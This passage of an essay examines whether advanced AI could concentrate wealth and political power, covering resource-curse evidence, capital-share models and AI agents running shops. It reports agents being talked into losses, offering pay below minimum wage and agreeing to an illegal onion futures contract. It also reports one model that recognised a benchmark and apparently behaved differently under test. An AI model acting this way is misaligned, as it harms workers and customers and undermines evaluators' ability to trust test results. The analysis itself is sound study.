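Governments could tax capital or consumption instead, so they need not go bankrupt, but they would depend on different people for revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and, by Drago's figure, only 6.5% in the United States. If a few AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, ministers would have to worry about keeping those companies profitable and in the country. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can already shift ownership of their software and other intangible assets to places with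 low taxes.

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that elected governments defer to business because jobs and prosperity depend on businesses choosing to invest. Today a government that offends one company can usually rely on thousands of others, but if it relied on three AI companies, it would find refusing one of them much harder.

Laine and Drago accept that the inertia of culture and institutions keeps states from simply following incentives, but they argue that competition between states weakens this inertia over the long run. The Intelligence Curse takes an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield and the rest of the population. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth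 became less concentrated. The worry is that AI will be more like bronze, although that partly depends on whether the best systems stay expensive.

### When do elites give way?

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ruling elites make concessions, such as sharing power, when doing so would hurt them less than either repression or the unrest they would otherwise face. The numbers in this table are invented to show how automation could change that choice.

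| What the elite does | Cost before automation | Cost after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 20 | 20 |
| Repress | 30 | 8 |
| Put up with unrest | 40 | 5 |

Before automation, the elite concedes because conceding costs 20, less than either enduring unrest or repressing it. After automation, machines keep the factories running during a strike, so unrest costs only 5, and surveillance and automated policing cut the cost of repression to 8. Conceding is now the most expensive choice, and the elite doesn't need to crack down on the protesters because ignoring them costs the least.

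But automation would also change what the protesters have to lose. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the rich receive a share θ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ and leave the rest to the poor. The poor get 1 − θ now and would get 1 − μ after a revolution, so they gain from one whenever θ is greater than μ. If a revolution succeeds only with probability p, and failure leaves the poor with nothing, they gain on average when p(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ.

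Suppose a revolution would destroy 30% of income. If the rich receive 60%, the poor would risk their 40% for a chance at the remaining 70%, so they would need a better than 57% chance of success. If automation raised the rich share to 90%, the poor would have only 10% to lose, and any chance better than one in seven would be enough. Automation could therefore make people more willing to revolt while making revolts easier to defeat. The leverage argument holds only if the second effect is larger. It may well be, but that depends on policing and weapons as well as on jobs.

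The table also favours the pessimists by fixing the cost of concession at 20. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payments to the public might cost the elite only 2 on this scale, and it would make them just to avoid unrest costing 5. Laine himself doesn't think material comfort is the main problem if AI is powerful enough. But although growth makes it cheaper to give people money, it doesn't necessarily make sharing political power less risky for the elite, which could still lose control of everything it owns.

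This difference matters because payments can stop. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why elites have sometimes extended the vote when they could have offered handouts. Unrest is temporary, and people have little reason to trust a promise that elites will keep paying after it ends. The vote gives them power that lasts beyond the crisis. On this account, workers who expect to lose their leverage should use it to obtain lasting rights, not just payments.

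Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote, is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main cases. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said that he wanted reform in order to prevent revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that places close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered another explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argued that much of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to hand out fewer favours and provide public goods such as sanitation. If they are right, some elites might keep supporting democracy even when they have no reason to fear the public.

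### The loop between economy and state

A government and an AI industry could each make the other less dependent on ordinary people, a process Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because of deliberate choices, such as how people vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

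Suppose companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors. Wages fall, and the government comes to rely on taxes from the companies. It then has a reason to give them cheap land, fast permits and light regulation, and it replaces many of its own officials with AI as well. The companies grow faster and have more to spend on lobbying, while citizens have less money to organise against them. At present people can use the state to correct the economy, or use their economic power to put pressure on the state, but in this feedback loop they lose both at once.

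This can happen without anyone planning it or AI systems seeking power, if each company and government department does what looks sensible given what its rivals are doing.

Many replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* accept that most people could lose power but deny that everyone would. One commenter in the paper's discussion thread expects shareholders to keep most of the surplus from companies run by AI, much as they do from companies run by human managers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may drive those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left.

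The same reply expresses doubt that competition would force the most powerful people to give up control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. If developers have solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), the reply's guess is that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

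One of the paper's co-authors answered that chief executives already understand only part of what their companies do, and that an executive who stops a harmful practice may lose business to a competitor who doesn't. Another co-author thinks that even perfectly loyal AI advisers might fail to get their clients out of an arms race. He is unsure, because nobody knows whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at the same time.

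The critics, though, concede that a few owners and officials could remain in charge while nobody else has any influence, which is what people who worry about AI wealth fear. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter calls this a problem but not an existential threat in itself, arguing that humanity's potential could technically be fulfilled even if a single billionaire ruled the Earth. Another commenter finds that view disgusting.

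Other critics question the theory's assumptions. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the theory assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own mistakes. Where institutions already fail to do so, people may have less time to respond than "gradual" suggests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause halfway, with many jobs gone but many others still essential, would leave the remaining workers considerable leverage.

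### Do oil states bear this out?

Laine and Drago named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments and slower growth than others. Oil states make a useful comparison because oil brings in a lot of money and employs few people. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) adds that oil is the easiest industry to tax, and that its high initial costs encourage state ownership. A government funded mainly by oil can neglect its taxpayers because it depends less on their money.

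The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and location in the Middle East. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of education and jobs that tend to produce demands for democracy.

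Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that comparisons between countries were misleading, because a country with oil may have been a dictatorship for some older reason. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general it didn't, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

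Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most of this long period was irrelevant, because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry, and Andersen and Ross's reanalysis of the data showed oil hindering democracy from about that time. Most published studies still find some political resource curse, but a credible minority find none or find it only in certain places and periods. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who gets the money, and a large AI industry might have little effect on a government that received only a small share of its profits.

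Oil can also make it easier for elites to accept democracy. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argued that rich people have less to fear from voters when oil pays for public services, because voters then have less reason to tax private fortunes. This may have helped democracy survive in Venezuela for several decades. The argument is less reassuring for AI, because AI profits would themselves be the private fortunes that voters wanted to tax.

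Dictators with similar resource income can behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among oil states where they say most citizens live in abject poverty, but these figures make that hard to believe.

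Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research The Intelligence Curse uses for this comparison, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and responded with public services, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict. This shows that people can have leverage over a ruler who doesn't need their work. Laine and Drago don't expect that leverage to last under advanced AI. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger has passed, and better surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove the danger altogether.

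Norway is the usual counterexample. About 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. But when Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Laine and Drago also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

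That is encouraging for countries that will have strong institutions when AGI arrives, but no country has tested whether good institutions can survive when the government needs almost nobody's work. Even Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, courts and oil platforms. Every oil state still depends on workers to some degree. In 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, and the Shah fell a few months later.

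Laine and Drago add that oil runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and educate their people, while AI keeps getting better. The comparison with oil could therefore understate the danger. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* rejects the standard story of the resource curse and thinks that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of us, whatever incentives governments had.

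### What would enforce the vote?

A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people and stop building monuments to AI. Most voters would have lost their wages, and they would greatly outnumber the owners of AI. In a working democracy, they could vote to tax AI profits and share out the money.

Retired people show that a large group can do very well in politics without doing any work that the state needs. They cannot strike, and most pay less tax than when they worked. Yet the US government spends about a fifth of its budget on Social Security, mainly for retirees, and politicians in both parties are afraid to cut it.

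But retirees rely on other people to make their votes count. Clerks run the elections, judges settle disputes, officials send out the payments, and police and soldiers obey the winner. Many of these people would refuse to help a losing president stay in office, and a president who knows this will usually leave.

Such refusals helped bring down President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986. About 30 computer operators walked out of the official election count, saying that the figures on the public display did not match their own. Two weeks later, part of the army turned against Marcos, and huge crowds protected the rebels. Soldiers would not fire on the crowds, and Marcos fled the country. If software had counted the votes and machines had done the soldiers' work, the result would have depended on whose instructions those systems followed.

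James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) explains why even selfish rulers might hold elections and respect the results. People who dislike their government are usually unsure whether others would join them in a revolt. If a ruler cancels or obviously steals an election, everyone learns at once that it is time to act, so rulers obey the rules to avoid giving that signal. If a revolt had no chance against an automated state, the ruler would have no reason to fear the signal.

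Votes would keep some value at first. Officials who believe in democracy could set up automated systems to respect election results, and rival members of the elite may prefer elections to fighting each other. The public would have the best chance of securing such arrangements while the state still depended on human officials. This would help only some countries, since just 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, according to Laine.

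Drago thinks the outcome will be fixed within one to five years after AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people becomes widely available. He gives no calculation for that estimate, and a large country could take much longer to replace its judges, police and election officials than its office workers.

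## How concentrated could ownership become?

The public would lose the most leverage if a small group owned nearly everything that produced income. AI companies are far from that today. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that pace, their combined annual revenue would be $108 billion, about a sixth of Walmart's. That is less than 0.1% of world GDP, which Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion, and about 0.4% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion.

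AI companies often quote a larger figure called a run rate, which projects a year's revenue from a short recent period. *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel) puts Anthropic's run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion on this kind of measure, which is hard to reconcile with quarterly revenue of only $10 billion.

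Neither company has much profit to spend on politics. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic came closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO*, 2026). But Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing. About half of that is due by 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds what the company now earns. It will owe much of the money even if demand falls short.

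The wealth is held as shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. OpenAI raised money the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). For investors to earn a 5% return on the combined $3 trillion, the two companies would need a steady profit of $150 billion a year, or about 0.13% of world GDP. Investors therefore seem to expect the companies to become very profitable but not to absorb the world economy. Share prices are an imperfect forecast, though, partly because very fast growth would raise interest rates, which would reduce what distant profits are worth today.

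Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how it votes. Control is therefore more concentrated than claims on the company's income, which are spread among employees, venture capital firms, chip makers and the public. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, roughly three times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

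### When does capital take a larger share?

Owning most of one industry doesn't make anyone rich enough to dominate an economy. Economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which has almost no effect on overall inequality. Concentrated ownership of AI would matter far more if capital took most of the income in the whole economy. Whether capital does so depends on how easily machines can replace people.

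Economists often describe output, Y, with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The important term is r. When r is 1, machines and workers are perfect substitutes. When r is below zero, they are complements, like left and right shoes, so more of one is little use without more of the other.

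In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Calculus gives this as aK^(r − 1)Y^(1 − r), so all the capital together earns aK^r Y^(1 − r). By the same steps, labour earns (1 − a)L^r Y^(1 − r). Dividing one by the other gives

capital income / labour income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K/L)^r

Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker and an output of 100, of which 40 goes to capital and 60 to labour. Capital per worker then rises a hundredfold.

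| Value of r | Output | Wages | Capital income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 87% |
| 0 | 631 | 379 | 252 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 244 | 229 | 15 | 6% |

When r is −0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn less from it than before. Trammell and Patel compare this to people who own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert turns into a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

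Wages rise in every row of the table, so a high capital share doesn't necessarily make workers poor, but it does make them weaker in any contest decided by money. When r is 0.5, wages more than quadruple, but owners' total income goes from two-thirds of workers' total income to almost seven times as much.

### Piketty's argument, past and future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or some other shock interrupts it, unless governments redistribute a great deal. The rich save more of their income than other people, and they earn higher returns on it.

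Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow as the rich accumulate capital. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital did not easily replace labour. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Inequality from this source therefore corrected itself. One review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

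Most inventions save labour, which also suggests that labour is the scarce input. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots. And if machines could already do without workers, better technology should have kept growth accelerating, but the richest economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries.

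Piketty's evidence on this point came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when they had less capital relative to output than before. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses in an analysis that excludes housing and treats depreciation differently. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, though by one measure it recently reached 44% in American business.

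They think AI will eventually make Piketty right. Once robots can do all the work, including building and running more robots, extra capital no longer needs human workers to be productive. Its owners can keep accumulating it without driving the return towards zero, and their share of income approaches 100%.

### What would human work earn?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He assumes that AGI can do any job with some finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food, science and security. Since the supply of people is limited, in his model computers eventually take over all bottleneck work or share it with people. People may keep doing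 other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because the computing has better uses.

No employer would pay a person more than it costs to do the same job with computing. If the computing needed to replace a bookkeeper cost $15,000 a year, no bookkeeper could earn more than that. Wages are limited in the same way in jobs that AI never takes over, because higher wages would make those jobs worth automating.

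In the simplest version, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is all the computing available, H is the computing it would take to do everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Labour's share is H / (Q + H). Since Q keeps growing and H does not, labour's share falls towards zero.

The same formula implies that a general strike would become weak. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by only H / (Q + H), which is labour's share of income. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed", refers to the contrast with today's economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working.

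Labour's share of income could take a while to fall. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. If copying a person's work took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' combined capacity. Until computing grew that much, labour could still receive at least half of all income. If capacity doubled every year, that growth would take 16 to 23 years. More efficient AI would shorten that time, but workers' leverage may not disappear as soon as someone builds AGI.

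Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for scarce land or energy, though Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. Some groups could still lose badly. If computing is already plentiful when a new AI skill arrives, wages in the affected jobs could drop suddenly. A shortage of computing would give people more time to move to other work.

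### Who would own the machines?

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone invested their wealth in the same way, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

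People with little wealth hold most of it in their houses, and a modest house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Company shares are likely to gain much more value. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public company shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1%.

Differences in saving and returns would widen these gaps. Suppose two groups each own half of all capital and live entirely off it. Both earn 10% a year, but one saves 80% of its income and the other saves 50%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 5% a year. After 50 years, the bigger savers own about 80% of the capital. If they also earned 12% instead of 10%, they would own almost 90%.

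The rich may earn more because they can invest in companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They gave xAI as an example of a company whose shares ordinary savers could not buy directly. Since then xAI has merged with SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, and Anthropic planned to reserve 15–20% of the shares in its own listing for small investors. This is some evidence that the public can still invest in such companies. However, Anthropic had only $41 million of revenue in 2023, and by the time the public could buy shares, it was worth about $1.5 trillion and earlier investors had already received most of the gains.

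New founders would rarely overtake the existing rich if AI systems owned by the existing rich started the new companies. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. They now grow by giving modern equipment to workers who earn less than those in rich countries, but cheap labour would no longer attract much investment.

### Could shares of wealth freeze?

A family that owned 1% of the world's resources a thousand years ago would be very unlikely to own 1% today, even if it had tried to invest everything. People have always been the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation or decide what it will want, so heirs squander fortunes, workers leave, and rulers' successors change course.

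Machines are different because whoever builds them can own them and may be able to control what they do. If machines also did all the useful work, someone who owned 1% of the world's resources could reinvest them and own 1% of a larger total each year. Anyone who spent more would own a shrinking share, until patient investors held almost everything and their shares hardly changed relative to one another. The distribution of wealth shortly after AGI arrived might then last for a very long time.

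This applies to foundations as well as families. A foundation whose AI managers never abandoned its mission could grow for centuries, and its wealth would grow faster than that of any family whose heirs spent freely. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and foundations to hold more of the world's wealth for this reason. But a freeze would require owners to keep control of their machines, and governments to leave their property alone, for centuries.

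### Could one firm or country outgrow the rest?

Shares of wealth stay fixed only if everyone's wealth grows at about the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could widen an early lead. Even ordinary differences in growth rates produce large gaps over time. If the US economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

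In ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. The leader pulls away if larger economies grow faster, which could happen if more AI and robots made it possible to improve AI and robots more quickly. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = 0.001Y²

The growth rate is then 0.001Y, so an economy of size 100 starts out growing at 10% per period and an economy of size 90 at 9%. The solution is 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − 0.001t, where Y₀ is the starting size. After nine periods, the larger economy has reached 1,000 and the smaller one about 474, so the larger economy's lead has grown from 11% to 111%.

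The same equation gives the leader an infinite economy after ten periods, so it can only describe growth until energy, materials or something else runs short. How much a lead matters depends on how long that growth lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a temporary leader could use the lead to secure scarce minerals and sites for power stations, or to build huge solar farms at sea or in space, so that others could not catch up afterwards.

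In Restrepo's model, the leader gets no such advantage. Output grows in proportion to computing, or somewhat faster if AI also does science, without exploding. But he takes the growth of computing as given, while the argument for a runaway leader depends on AI speeding up that growth.

So far, an early lead in AI has not guaranteed a lasting one. Anthropic once trailed OpenAI, but its quarterly revenue is now 70% higher than OpenAI's. Followers can also learn from a leader's products. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rivals training their own models on Claude's answers. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best systems to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling them. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if AI systems did nearly all the research, but it does make a permanent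 lead seem less inevitable.

### What could keep ownership from concentrating?

People might keep paying for human work even when machines could do it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still watch humans play. As machine-made goods got cheaper, customers might spend more of their money on human performers, carers and teachers, which could keep labour's share of income well above zero.

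Trammell and Patel reply that machines can replace people in many jobs if customers find them good enough. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist was always available, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Some people probably would, because they care who is listening as well as how well the therapy works. But that preference protects labour's share only if the people with money spend it. If owners spent 30% of their income and saved the rest, and a fifth of that spending went on human services, those services would receive only 6% of the owners' income.

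Earlier technologies suggest that competition could pass much of the gain to customers. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people buying and selling goods, not to railway owners. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine's essay, gives IBM and Yahoo as examples of early leaders that failed to get rich from the computing and internet revolutions. Something similar is happening with ChatGPT, since only about 8.5% of its weekly users pay for it and OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

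This is a good reason to doubt that one AI company will own everything, but a much weaker reason to expect labour to keep its share, because the formulas above already assume perfect competition. If rivalry between AI developers cuts prices, some of the benefit goes to the owners of other businesses that use AI. Even if goods become very cheap, an unemployed person with no capital still needs money to buy them.

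New bottlenecks might also move wealth to the owners of whatever stays scarce. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is worth $3.6 trillion, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But Alexander notes that Nvidia's work is intellectual, so a sufficiently advanced AI could replace it too, and value might then move to factories and other physical capital. Such shifts would make it hard to predict who would end up rich, but they wouldn't necessarily make ownership less concentrated, since chip factories and power stations are also capital. Trammell and Patel doubt that natural resources will be the main bottleneck soon, because they now account for only about 5% of world income.

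Inheritance could break up the largest fortunes, as it has in the past. A fortune divided among four children in each generation is in 16 pieces after two. But this works only if owners die, have several children and divide the money, and a trust can keep a fortune together indefinitely. Alexander also suggests that age could divide people as much as class. If everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half their income would have $25 million a year later, while a newcomer would start with $50,000.

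The larger uncertainty is political. The economic models assume that courts will protect property of any size, that people will remain the owners, and that those people will be able to direct machines much more capable than themselves. Alexander thinks AI might disrupt property relations so thoroughly that today's claims would mean nothing, although he doubts that companies or governments would choose to build AI that acted so independently of them.

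He thinks government intervention is more likely. Voters who accept large fortunes today because they think investment depends on them might be less tolerant of immortal billionaires whose machines did all the work. Even a modest tax could make a fortune's share of total wealth shrink. If the economy grew by 20% a year and a fortune that began as 10% of all wealth grew by only 15% after tax, it would be about 1% of all wealth after 50 years. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, though they expect capital to move abroad more readily to escape tax.

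Extreme concentration requires an unusual state that reliably protects enormous private fortunes but never taxes them enough to stop their growth. Owners could arrange this if they captured the government. Otherwise, they would depend on a government that could take their property whenever it chose.

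## Could AI systems acquire wealth and political influence themselves?

The economic models of concentrated ownership assume that people own the machines and collect their earnings. To become a rich political actor itself, an AI system would have to earn money, keep control of it and spend it on politics. Today's systems earn very little, generally cannot own property and are not allowed to donate to US candidates. But a system can act through a company or a willing person, and it may be able to change people's minds without spending any money.

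### Earning: AI systems as shopkeepers

The best-known experiments put an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, in charge of a small shop. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests such agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that consisted of a refrigerator and some baskets of goods. The agent managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it lost money, in part because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

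In the second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers online and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. People still approved the purchases, stacked the shelves and got the agent out of bad deals.

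Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both agents ran on the same model.

Both agents were easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When the staff voted on a name for the manager, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim that a whole part of the company had backed one name. It then mistook the vote for an election and announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave in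 business like a friend who wants to be nice. Futurism reports that the agent serving journalists in the Wall Street Journal's office started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

In April 2026 Andon Labs tried a larger business, giving an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with three human employees. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the use of its AI. But *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* (Entrepreneur) reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, so one of the two articles may have confused the money left with the money lost.

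Even the smaller figure probably understates the shop's loss. If $60,000 remained after $20,000 of sales, the shop had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the AI bill add up to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs was presumably paying some of the costs separately. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, and it was taking about $130.

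Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary retail errors, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle and charging $48 for a $25 book. Others came from forgetting things or being too agreeable. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

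Luna's ability to hire people may matter more than its losses. Fortune (2026) describes a café, also set up by Andon Labs, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. An AI system with money could therefore hire people to do physical work and would not need a robot body.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The table combines that leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

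| Who runs the machine | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

The human figure is Andon Labs' own estimate, cited by the research organisation Epoch AI on its page about the test. By that estimate, the best model earned about a quarter of what a skilled person could.

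Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves when tested more than how it would run a real shop.

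Agents can also trade with one another. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week, with an agent on each side of every sale. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The deals averaged about $22, and all the money belonged to the employees.

AI systems might earn more from other work than from running a shop, since they are much better at writing software than at choosing merchandise. But an agent working for itself would have to pay for its own computing, and Luna's sales barely covered that cost alone. It would also compete with every other copy of the same model. To get rich, it would need something its copies lacked, such as a head start, secret information or loyal customers.

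### Holding: property without a legal owner

An entity has to be a legal person to own property or sign a contract in its own name, but it doesn't have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and so are some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, concludes that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personhood, but that none is required to and none should for now.

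One of his objections is that manufacturers could use their machines to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Giving the car its own money would answer that objection, but a machine would then own wealth.

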